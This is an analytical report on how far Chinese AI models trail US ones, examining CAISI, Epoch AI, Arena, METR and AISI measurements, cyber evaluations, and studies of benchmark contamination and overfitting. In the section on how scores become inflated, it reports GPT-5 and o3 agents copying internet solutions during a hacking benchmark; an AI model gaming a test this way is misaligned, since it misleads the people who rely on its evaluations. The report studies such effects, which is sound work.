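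The narrow CAISI interval reflects how precisely the fit locates a model's ability, given the chosen questions and the formula. It does not cover the possibility that different tests would give another answer, or the uncertainty over which US model counts as the match, so it doesn't mean that the lag is known to within half a month. The 95 per cent band that CAISI draws for its trend lines contains every plausible straight line for the frontier, but it also takes the tests as given.

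The intervals are much wider for models with few or inconsistent scores. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores fall between 10 and 90 per cent after rescaling, because scores near either end are poor measures of capability. Even so, the September interval for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max runs from 140.5 to 157.8. That width equals more than a year of progress at the US frontier, so a capability lag based on this model would be of almost no use.

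Item response theory handles missing scores well when the gaps are unrelated to the model's ability. CAISI, for example, ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro on only some of the CTF-Archive-Diamond exercises and estimated the full score of 32 per cent from those. But missing scores can also create bias if a developer publishes only the benchmarks on which its model did well. Epoch AI acknowledges this risk and tries to reduce it by running its own tests and using leaderboards that publish results regardless of outcome. It also says in its FAQ that the index may overestimate models whose developers optimised them for known benchmarks.

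### Equal weight for each subject

CAISI gives each area equal weight, which is a judgement about what matters and increases the gap for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In the results CAISI published in May, the model nearly matched GPT-5.5 on all three mathematics benchmarks, but it was more than 30 points behind on the one cyber benchmark and the one abstract reasoning benchmark. Under equal weighting, the abstract reasoning benchmark counts as much as the three mathematics benchmarks combined.

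Raw scores give a rough idea of the effect. Averaged by subject area, GPT-5.5 scored 83 per cent and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 63, a gap of 20 points. Weighting the nine benchmarks equally gives averages of 87 and 72, a gap of about 14. These are plain averages, whereas CAISI uses a statistical fit that also includes older benchmarks.

In that fit, nearly solved tests have little influence even before any weighting. The information a question gives about a model's ability is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the model's chance of solving it. That product is 0.25 for a question the model solves half the time and 0.03 for one it solves 97 per cent of the time. The maths tests therefore had almost no effect on the gap between the strongest models. The eight-month lag depended mainly on the harder tests, including PortBench, an unpublished software test that CAISI wrote.

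Weighting subjects equally is still defensible, because counting each benchmark equally would make the result depend on how many tests exist in each subject, and there are many more maths tests than good tests of abstract reasoning. Epoch AI's approach avoids choosing weights by hand, but it gives subjects with many informative benchmarks more influence on the score.

### The US government as grader

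CAISI is a US agency with an interest in how far Chinese models trail American ones. Its parent institute belongs to the Department of Commerce, which also administers the chip export controls. A longer lag can be taken as evidence that those controls work, or that buyers should prefer US models. CAISI also controlled the test conditions, and outsiders can't inspect its unpublished questions.

CAISI's main safeguard is that it fixed its benchmark suite in advance, so it could not drop a test on which DeepSeek-V4-Pro did unexpectedly well. This does not show that the original selection was neutral, and the benchmarks changed between May and July, so the two evaluations did not use the same suite.

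Running the Chinese models badly could also make them look weak, perhaps by accident. CAISI ran them on its own servers with the developers' recommended settings. It reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond and GLM-5.2's published scores on that test and a mathematics competition. For the mathematics tests, it used a prompt from Z.ai, without which scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower.

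These checks are good evidence that the models were working properly when they answered questions. They are weaker evidence for tasks in which a model acts as an agent, using software tools over many steps, and much of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's lag came from such tasks. CAISI gave every model the same basic agent program and token budget. That is fair in one sense, but a model tuned for a different program could do worse than it would in normal use. CAISI says its scores on the software test SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably for reasons like these. This applies to US models too, and nothing CAISI published shows that Chinese models are affected more.

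In July, CAISI also tested US models with their outer safeguards switched off to measure their full capability. That is reasonable for measuring the frontier, but ordinary customers get versions that may refuse some requests, so the scores may overstate what they can do with the US models, especially on cyber tasks.

The strongest evidence against the charge of bias comes from outside CAISI. On Epoch AI's index, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores within a point of the US model that CAISI chose as its match. Hindustan Times reports that Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found a lag of eight to ten months for Chinese models on unpublished tests, at least as long as the lag CAISI found.

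## How the choice of benchmark changes the lag

The lag an index shows still depends on which tests it includes, because Chinese models are much closer to the US frontier on some tests than on others. In one essay, scaling01 put Kimi K3 about 1.5 months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests, and about five months behind on the ECI.

The range is wider for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which came out in April 2026. By DeepSeek's own figures, it was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. On the tests CAISI chose, it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

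### Benchmarks chosen by the developer

A developer that announces a model also decides which results to publish. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the model's launch announcement, has a table of 35 results under four headings. "Agentic" tests are those in which a model uses tools over many steps, for example to search the web or fill in a spreadsheet. These are K3's wins against three US models:

| Heading | Results | Ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 | Ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol | Ahead of Claude Fable 5 |
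|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 8 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Agentic | 12 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Reasoning and knowledge | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Vision | 12 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| All | 35 | 30 | 19 | 12 |

K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 29 of the 32 coding, agentic and vision results, but on only one of the three reasoning and knowledge results. Three results are too few to measure a weakness in those areas, but the total depends on the mix of tests, and it might have been quite different with 12 knowledge tests and three vision tests.

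scaling01 also points out what is missing. Moonshot reported no tests of cyber skills, biology, chemistry or very long documents, and no serious mathematics. Independent testers have since measured K3 on cyber skills and advanced mathematics, and it was well behind the best US models on both. Moonshot may have left these subjects out for that reason. It also sells coding and office tools, though, so it had an ordinary commercial reason to report coding and office tests.

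Counting wins makes small differences look larger than they are. Five of K3's 19 wins over GPT-5.6 Sol were by less than one point. Five of the tests appear twice, with and without tools, so the 35 results cover only 30 tests. The models also ran under different conditions. K3 ran several of the coding tests in Moonshot's own agent program, though this hardly mattered on DeepSWE, a software test, where it scored 67.5 in that program and 67.3 in a neutral one. In at least one test, requests that Fable 5 refused went to the weaker Opus 4.8, which could have lowered Fable 5's score.

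Little evidence suggests that Moonshot rigged the comparison. Moonshot wrote three of the tests itself, and K3 came first on none of them. Moonshot also acknowledges in its announcement that K3 trails Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, which is a weaker conclusion than a reader would draw from K3's wins alone.

Even within the suite that CAISI fixed in advance, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's lag depends heavily on which tests one looks at. These are plain averages of CAISI's published scores:

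| Tests | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five science and mathematics tests | 94% | 89% | 91% |
| Four tests of cyber skills, software and abstract reasoning | 77% | 62% | 49% |

Opus 4.6 came out 11 weeks before DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The Chinese model appears less than three months behind if it is tested only on science and mathematics, but further behind if it is tested only on the other subjects. According to CAISI, it did worse on several tests whose results DeepSeek had not reported, including PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Some of the questions in those tests are unpublished, so leaked questions from other tests could also explain part of the difference.

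### The weight of agent tasks

Artificial Analysis (2026) gave K3 a score of 57 on its index, third behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. scaling01 calculated a lag of 1.5 months by interpolating between the release dates of the US models on either side of that score. Opus 4.8, the next one below, came out 1.6 months before K3, and Fable 5, the next one above, came out 1.2 months before. The gap between the Chinese and US trend lines on the same index is longer, at 2.9 months.

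Artificial Analysis sets the weights of the tests in its index by hand. By scaling01's count, agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 per cent of the index, and K3 did best in these areas in Moonshot's table. The index also doesn't adjust for how hard each test is or how well it separates strong models, whereas the ECI does so through item response theory. scaling01 therefore regards the index as a measure of everyday usefulness rather than general ability, but accepts that its rankings agree well with users' experience.

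The two indices agree fairly well about K3 itself. scaling01 fitted a formula that converts Artificial Analysis scores into ECI scores. It puts K3, which scored 57, at an ECI of 158.3 (80 per cent interval 154.5 to 162.0). Epoch AI gave K3 an ECI of 157.3 in September. Both figures are below GPT-5.4 Pro's 158.6, so even the converted score would give a lag of more than four months.

The indices rank K3 differently against US models. On the Artificial Analysis index, no US model scored above K3 until Fable 5 in June. On the ECI, GPT-5.4 Pro was already ahead in March, but only by about one point. The best US score on the ECI rose by roughly one or two points between GPT-5.4 Pro and Fable 5, and when scores rise that slowly, a small change in the ranking moves the matching date by months.

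If scaling01's trend lines hold, Chinese models will overtake US models on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027 but never on the ECI. A forecast that far ahead depends heavily on the choice of curve. Because the Artificial Analysis index cannot go above 100, scaling01 had to assume how progress slows as scores approach that limit.

Weighting agent tasks heavily is reasonable if the question is which model a business should buy. K3 is also strong on agent tasks outside the well-known public tests. Artificial Analysis rated K3 second on AA-Briefcase, its own benchmark of unpublished office tasks with thousands of input files, with a score of 1543 to Fable 5's 1574. The 1.5-month lag is a fair estimate for that kind of work but a poor one for mathematics or hacking, where K3 was much weaker.

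### Saturated tests

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro were 33 points apart on ARC-AGI-2, but both scored 96 per cent on PUMaC 2024, a university-run mathematics competition.

The competition result is weak evidence that the two models are equally good at mathematics, because the test barely separates models of very different ability. GPT-5.4 mini scored 93 per cent on the same questions, three percentage points from GPT-5.5, yet CAISI rates it more than 500 points lower overall, which makes its odds of solving a typical task about 19 times lower. A saturated test like this also tends to produce a lag of zero, because the usual method looks for an earlier US model that scored higher, and there may be none.

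New tests usually restore the gap between US and Chinese models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which researchers write a benchmark to separate current models, developers improve on it until it is saturated, and the field moves on to a harder one. The paper divides the period since 2022 into three eras and uses different tests for each. The early tests included school-level word problems and short programming exercises. Olympiad-style mathematics and difficult expert questions came with the first reasoning models in late 2024, followed by long software and research tasks in 2025.

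On the early tests, DeepSeek-V3 scored 94.1 in December 2024, against 95.5 for GPT-4o, so an analyst using those tests would have found almost no gap. But OpenAI had released o1-preview three months earlier, and that model's advance was in the kind of reasoning that the early tests barely measured.

For each era, Cloutier and colleagues measured how long open-weight models took to match the first important closed model:

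| Closed model | First open-weight model to match it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 8.5 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 months |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months |

They conclude that the time open models take to catch up roughly halves with each era. Three eras are little evidence for that trend, and the result depends on using Opus 4.5 as the starting point for the third. GPT-5.2 came out less than three weeks later and scored higher on their tests. Measured from GPT-5.2, the catch-up time fell by less than a third. The open model that caught up in the first era was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, so that era's figure doesn't show how quickly Chinese developers caught up.

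Cloutier and colleagues doubt that their own scores fully reflect usefulness. They say K3 may score above Fable 5 on their combined measure, which would make K3's lag zero, but their staff still prefer Fable 5 for daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better products and partly to how easily developers can train for public tests.

### Why a 3 per cent gap is not a short lag

In October 2026, Lea reported a 3 per cent gap on LiveBench between DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, which scored 81.1, and Anthropic's best model, which scored 83.4. The gap looks much larger when measured by points lost, because DeepSeek's model lost 18.9 points, 14 per cent more than the 16.6 that Anthropic's lost.

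Percentage gaps also shrink as a test becomes saturated, even if the lag stays the same. Suppose that two countries' scores follow the same S-shaped curve over time, with the follower always exactly six months behind:

| Time | Leader's score | Follower's score | Gap as a share of the leader's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 73.1 | 50.0 | 32% |
| After 6 months | 88.1 | 73.1 | 17% |
| After 12 months | 95.3 | 88.1 | 8% |
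| After 18 months | 98.2 | 95.3 | 3% |

The gap falls from 32 per cent to 3 per cent although the follower has gained no time at all.

This probably doesn't explain the whole change on LiveBench, where the gap was 15 per cent earlier in 2026 and The Business Times gives about 9 per cent for May. On the curve in the example, a follower six months behind a leader on 83.4 would trail by about 18 points rather than two. Chinese models did get closer on LiveBench, unless its practical maximum is far below 100. To say how much closer in months, an analyst would need the date when a US model first scored 81.1. The search could start with the oldest of the five models from outside China that ranked above V4.1 Flash, which came sixth.

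Percentages make even less sense on Arena, a website that rates models by having people vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models. Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gives figures from Stanford University's annual AI Index. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had a rating of 1,503 and led the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0, by 2.7 per cent, or about 39 points.

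As on CAISI's scale, only the difference between two ratings has a meaning. On the usual scale for such ratings, the chance that voters prefer the stronger model is:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d / 400))

Here d is the difference in points. With d = 39, Opus 4.6 would win about 56 of every 100 decided votes against Dola-Seed-2.0. If Arena added 1,000 to every rating, this win rate would not change, but the percentage gap would fall from 2.7 to 1.6 per cent. If it subtracted 1,000, the gap would rise to 8.4 per cent. Any percentage gap between ratings is therefore arbitrary.

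The rating gap can be roughly converted to months. Caixin Global reports that DeepSeek-R1 had a rating of 1,400 in February 2025 and trailed OpenAI's o1 by 0.4 per cent, which puts o1 at about 1,406. The top US rating therefore rose by about 97 points in 13 months, or 7.5 points a month. At that rate, a 39-point gap is a lag of about five months, close to the lags on the ECI. The conversion assumes that ratings from the two dates are on the same scale, which is uncertain because Arena's pool of models changes.

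Stanford's gap grew from 0.4 to 2.7 per cent over those 13 months, while Bloomberg's shrank from 15 to 3 per cent during 2026. The gaps come from different tests with different scales, so their similar final values are not evidence for each other.

### Front-end coding

Chinese models don't trail in at least one area, front-end coding, which is the part of programming that deals with what users see. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that K3 was the first Chinese model to lead Arena's front-end coding ranking, with a rating of 1,679 to Fable 5's 1,631 and GPT-5.6 Sol's 1,618. By the formula above, voters would prefer K3's work to Fable 5's about 57 per cent of the time.

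According to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), in Arena's general text ranking K3 also tied with GPT-5.6 Sol, which was only a week older, and outranked the standard version of Opus 4.8. Those results were hours old, and early ratings can change as more votes come in.

Arena is a good test of what people like, which is a large part of what matters for web pages. It is a weaker test of correctness, because voters can easily see that a page looks better but may not notice a security flaw in the code or a wrong step in a proof.

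K3 also did well at the more technical coding work of speeding up kernels, the small programs that run calculations on AI chips. Faster kernels let AI researchers run more experiments on the same chips. Moonshot gave several models up to 24 hours to do this work, and K3 was competitive with Fable 5 and substantially better than Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But the four tasks included kernels for two of Moonshot's own model designs, Kimi Delta Attention and Attention Residuals, which may have given K3 an advantage.

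### Mathematics

FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by Epoch AI, gives almost the opposite result. K3 solved about 39 per cent of the expert-written problems in Tier 4, the hardest tier, according to The Decoder, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models solved close to 90 per cent. scaling01 notes that K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath. That model came out on 11 December 2025, so K3 trailed by more than seven months in advanced mathematics.

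On competition mathematics, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had almost no lag three months earlier. The measured lag in mathematics can therefore be near zero or more than half a year, depending on how hard the questions are. FrontierMath is better for comparing the strongest models, because competition problems can no longer separate them. However, some US models already scored near 90 per cent on FrontierMath's Tier 4 in July 2026, so it was also close to no longer separating them.

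### Cyber skills

AISI's estimate of four to seven months combines two kinds of test that give different lags. The first kind is narrow tasks that each require one skill, such as finding a weakness in a program or breaking a cipher. AISI used 70 of them, at four levels from novice to expert, and gave each model five attempts at each. The second kind is cyber ranges, which are simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

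| Chinese model | Narrow tasks: similar US model | Lag | The Last Ones: similar US model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |

Both Chinese models were further behind on the long attack than on the narrow tasks. AISI trusts the narrow tasks more because it has only a few cyber ranges and cannot tell whether a model that stops halfway through one lacks the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. The narrow tasks are therefore better for measuring knowledge and technique. The ranges are closer to what an attacker would want a model to do, although they have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

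AISI did not spend time tuning its setup for the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Tuning it might shorten the measured lags a little.

Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on The Last Ones, a simulated cyberattack, but far worse than the best US models. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 completed an average of 17 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable US models finished it in six and seven.

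The second test, ExploitBench, measures how well a model can turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24. The leading US models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to The Decoder. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. K3 never achieved this, while the best US models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

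A score of zero shows that K3 is below the level that the hardest part of the test requires, but not how far below, just as a score of 100 per cent doesn't show how far a model is above the level a test requires. UK AISI and CAISI gave no lag in months and described their results as preliminary because they could run only some of their usual tests on K3. As in CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, the US models ran without their outer safeguards.

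### Time horizons

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete, where length is the time a human expert needs. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.

In June 2025, METR concluded that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about as capable of independent work as the US frontier of late 2024. Its data also allow lags for individual models. The lower figure in each range counts from the first US model with a longer horizon, and the upper figure counts from the previous US record:

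| Chinese model | Released | Time horizon | US models on either side | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 5 minutes | just below GPT-4 | at least 18 months |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 18 minutes | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and o1-preview | 3.4 to 6.2 months |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 27 minutes | o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 3.0 to 4.3 months |
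| DeepSeek-R1, May version | May 2025 | 31 minutes | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) and o1 | 5.7 to 7.2 months |

Qwen2.5-72B was much smaller than DeepSeek-V3 and was not the best model China could build, so its 18-month lag does not show how far behind China was as a whole. The DeepSeek lags are similar to those on the ECI.

These lag estimates are also very uncertain. METR's 95 per cent interval for the time horizon of the May version of R1 runs from 13 to 64 minutes. If we hold the US values fixed and measure the lag from the US model with the next higher value, the lag is 11 months at the low end of that interval and 1.4 months at the high end. METR also spent only about one working day per Chinese model on getting the best performance out of it, less than it had spent on some US models, which may have made the Chinese models look weaker.

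The forum user louismegatron argues that Chinese models can match US ones on METR's tasks by trying twice, and still cost less. Two attempts would raise a 50 per cent success rate to 75 per cent if they were independent, but they are not. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at roughly a third and always failed at another third. If it succeeded half the time on the rest, a second attempt would raise its success rate only from 50 to 58 per cent. If Chinese models behave the same way, retrying closes much less of the gap than that 75 per cent calculation implies. Someone would also have to recognise which attempt had worked.

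Time horizons use a unit that people outside the field can understand, but they give no estimate of the lag for the Chinese models of 2026. METR last added a Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, to its published results in November 2025, and louismegatron notes that METR's results on the larger set of tasks it has used since then include no Chinese models. METR also warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so the tasks may soon be too easy to measure a lag at the frontier.

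## Fresh and held-out tests of benchmark overfitting

DeepSeek-V4-Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 7 points on SWE-bench Verified, a software test with questions and answers online, and by 34 points on PortBench, a software test that CAISI has not published. V4-Pro may be weaker at what PortBench measures. But its score on the public test may also be too high, either because the questions were in its training data or because DeepSeek trained it for tests of that kind. If many Chinese models have this problem, public benchmarks understate the capability lag and overstate how much it differs from the compute lag.

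Researchers look for benchmark overfitting by comparing a model's score on a well-known test with its score on questions it can't have seen. These may come from a held-out test, which is kept unpublished, or a fresh test, written after the model's training data ended.

Overfitting distorts the lag only if it is worse on one side. On an index with a linear scale:

error in the lag (years) = (inflation of the Chinese score − inflation of the US score) ÷ points the US frontier gains per year

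Suppose public tests add three points to a Chinese model's ECI score and one point to the scores of US models. At a growth rate of 14 points a year, the measured lag would be too short by 2/14 of a year, or 1.7 months. If both sides gained three points, the measured lag would be correct. A study that finds overfitting in a Chinese model is therefore weak evidence about the lag unless it also tests US models in the same way.

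### How scores become inflated

The most direct cause is a leak. Developers gather training text from the web, including sites where people have posted benchmark questions together with the official solutions. A model that has memorised an answer can repeat it without solving the problem. Let c be the share of a test's questions that a model has memorised, and a the share it would solve without having seen any of them. If the model always gets the memorised questions right, and they are no easier than the rest:

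measured score = c + (1 − c) × a

inflation = c × (1 − a)

A model that has memorised half of a test gains 35 points if it could otherwise solve 30 per cent of the questions, but only 5 points if it could solve 90 per cent.

The weaker of two models gains more from the same leak of test questions. If a US model could solve 70 per cent of a test without having seen the questions, a Chinese model could solve 50 per cent, and both had memorised 30 per cent of the questions, they would score 79 and 65 per cent. The gap would shrink from 20 points to 14 even though the two developers had been equally careless.

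Close copies of a question can have a similar effect, and they can exist before the test does. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) searched the web for the problems of two 2025 mathematics contests. They found similar versions of 8 of the 30 problems in AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, and of 1 of the 30 in HMMT, a harder university-run tournament. Most of these were easier problems, and the researchers concluded that the overlap did not affect the overall results.

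A developer can also inflate a score without a leak, by training on large numbers of similar questions or by keeping whichever version of the model does best on the benchmark. The model then picks up habits that suit the test. When Balunovic and colleagues gave models problems that required a written proof, some models put a box around the entire proof or assumed the answer had to be a number. Both habits make sense on the best-known mathematics benchmarks, which score only the final answer.

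Finally, an agent with internet access can look up answers during a test. CAISI examined transcripts of its own runs on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, and found three cases in which GPT-5 had used a solution from the internet and one in which o3 had. It found none for DeepSeek's R1 models or Alibaba's QwQ. These cases would have inflated the US scores and so overstated the Chinese models' lag. CAISI describes a similar problem on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks are real bugs that already have public fixes.

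### Rewriting a known test

One way to detect overfitting is to write a new version of an old test and see whether scores fall. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8k, a set of school-level word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. They called the new version GSM1k. A fall in scores means something only if the new questions are no harder than the old ones, so the researchers built the set in three steps:

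1. Annotators wrote each question by hand, without help from language models. They saw three GSM8k questions that needed a given number of steps and wrote a new one of the same length.
2. Other annotators solved each question without seeing the answer, and the team discarded any question on which the two answers differed. Of 2,108 questions, 1,375 survived this step and a final audit.
3. The team discarded further questions until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8k, because models make more mistakes with larger numbers. This left 1,205.

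Three checks tested how closely GSM1k matched GSM8k. When 19 people tried to pick out the one GSM1k question from a group of five, they succeeded 21.8 per cent of the time, barely more than the 20 per cent expected from guessing. Another 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8k questions and 4.36 GSM1k questions in 15 minutes, so the new questions may have been slightly easier. Two models whose training data predated GSM8k scored about the same on both sets.

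These are eight of the models they tested. A negative drop means that the model did better on the new questions, and the drops come from unrounded scores:

| Model | Developer's country | GSM8k | GSM1k | Drop | Drop with another prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | China | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Yi-34B-Chat | China | 68.5% | 65.0% | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | China | 18.7% | 21.7% | −3.1 | 6.4 |
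| Phi-2 | US | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | US | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | US | 91.4% | 90.0% | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | US | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | US | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 | −0.6 |

Small Chinese and US models did worse on the new questions. With the standard prompt, Yi-6B-Chat, from the Chinese start-up 01.AI, had the largest drop of any model, but Microsoft's Phi-2 and Meta's small Llama 3 dropped nearly as much.

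DeepSeek-Math shows that such a result can depend on the prompt. With the standard prompt, it seemed to do better on the new questions than on the old ones, but it scored only 19 per cent on the old ones, compared with 76 per cent with the other prompt. The low score may be because the marking software counted correct answers as wrong if their format differed from the examples. With the other prompt, DeepSeek-Math's score fell from the old questions to the new ones by the second-largest amount in the study.

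The strongest models' scores hardly dropped. Zhang and colleagues suggest that frontier developers may clean their training data more carefully, or that their models may be able to solve such easy questions whether or not they have seen them. They lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only model from the French company Mistral without signs of overfitting, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

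Under the inflation formula, if GPT-4o could solve 93 per cent of the questions unaided, memorising a fifth of the test would raise its score by only 1.4 points. With about 1,200 questions in each set, a difference that small could easily be chance. GSM1k therefore can't show whether GPT-4o had seen GSM8k, only that seeing it would have helped little.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much probability each model assigned to the exact wording of the GSM8k questions, which should be higher for text it has trained on. Models that assigned more probability tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was only 0.36. The Llemma models had a few GSM8k questions in their training data but showed almost no overfitting. Math-Shepherd, one of the most overfitted models, assigned the wording a fairly low probability. The researchers suspect that it learned the patterns of correct GSM8k solutions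 from the system that scored its reasoning during training, which a search for leaked questions would not detect.

GSM1k can't be used to correct estimates of how far Chinese models trail US models, because the study included no Chinese model near the frontier at the time, and grade-school arithmetic has long been too easy to distinguish strong models. Even so, its method of matching difficulty is the best of any test described here.

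### Completing a question from its first part

If a model can complete a question from only part of its text, the question was probably in its training data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B for comparison. The lead researchers work at Fudan University in Shanghai, so rivalry with China is unlikely to have motivated the result.

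Researchers gave each model the first part of a question and counted how often its continuation matched the rest word for word. In one example, the prompt was only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B completed the question correctly (it asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power) and gave the right answer, 7. Llama produced a different question, about divisors.

This table gives the percentage of questions that each model completed exactly after seeing the first 60 per cent:

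| Test | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two tests came out after Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024. The Qwen models could complete none of the questions in them, which is strong evidence that they were recalling the MATH-500 questions rather than guessing the endings. Qwen2.5-Math also answered 53.6 per cent of the MATH-500 questions correctly after seeing only 60 per cent of the text, compared with 2.4 per cent for Llama. On LiveMathBench, Qwen2.5-Math answered 2 per cent correctly and Llama 1 per cent.

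The older Minerva Math benchmark was public well before Qwen2.5, yet the models could complete almost none of it, so contamination has to be checked separately for each test. The results also depend on how much of each question is in the prompt. Given 80 per cent of each question, Llama completed 10 per cent of AIME 2025. It can't have memorised those questions, but the last few words of a question are sometimes easy to guess.

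Wu and colleagues then tested how contamination affects later training. Other researchers had found that reinforcement learning improved Qwen2.5's scores on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random. Wu's team reproduced this result, but Llama gained little or nothing from the same procedure. To find out why, they repeated the training on new arithmetic problems generated by a program. Only correct rewards gave steady improvement. Random rewards made the training unstable, and rewards for wrong answers quickly made the model worse. They concluded that random rewards had only helped Qwen recall what it had memorised, although part of the apparent gain came from the model getting used to the prompt format.

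It is harder to say how much the leak raised Qwen's score. The model had memorised about half of MATH-500, but it could probably have solved many of those questions anyway. By the formula, the leak added about 16 points if the model could solve 70 per cent of them unaided, and about five if it could solve 90 per cent. Both models are small, and nobody measures the 2026 frontier with MATH-500.

The method works best on open-weight models because it feeds the model raw text without chat formatting, which providers of closed models usually don't allow. Outsiders can therefore catch a Chinese open-weight model repeating a test far more easily than a closed US one, so a collection of published cases would make Chinese models look worse even if leaks were equally common.

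### Contests held after a model's release

New mathematics contests take place every year, and their organisers check that the problems are original. Balunovic and colleagues use these contests as fresh tests. By their 2025 paper, they had tested more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven contests, usually within hours or days of each contest, with four attempts per problem.

To look for contamination, they compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, using human results to account for differences in difficulty. A score that puts a contestant in the top 10 per cent one year should be equivalent to a score that does so the next year. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 exam than this equivalence predicts, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, the most extreme case, scored about 40 points higher. The gap was much smaller on HMMT, perhaps because it is less famous and fewer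 people include it in training data.

The researchers believe that most leading models, not only Chinese ones, had trained on the 2024 exam. QwQ's result is good evidence of unusually heavy contamination in one Chinese model, but showing a national difference would require the average excess for each country. Balunovic and colleagues also found early in 2025 that reasoning models' strong results on older contests carried over well to new ones, so most of the models' progress in mathematics was real.

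The headline results of *MathArena* are not a clean test of Chinese models, although the contests were new. The Chinese models in the main table are GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which came out in July and September 2025, after the four contests it covers. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also came out after them. The table does allow a comparison between AIME, which is famous, and CMIMC, a less well-known university contest:

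| Model | AIME 2025 | CMIMC 2025 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.0% | 90.0% | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 91.7% | 75.6% | 16.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.2% | 66.9% | 17.3 |
| GLM-4.5 | 93.3% | 71.3% | 22.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.5% | 58.1% | 29.4 |

Google's Gemini dropped more from AIME to CMIMC than either Chinese model did, and Claude dropped slightly more than DeepSeek's model. The Chinese models' larger drops compared with GPT-5 therefore don't by themselves show that their developers trained for AIME. CMIMC may be harder for every model except the strongest.

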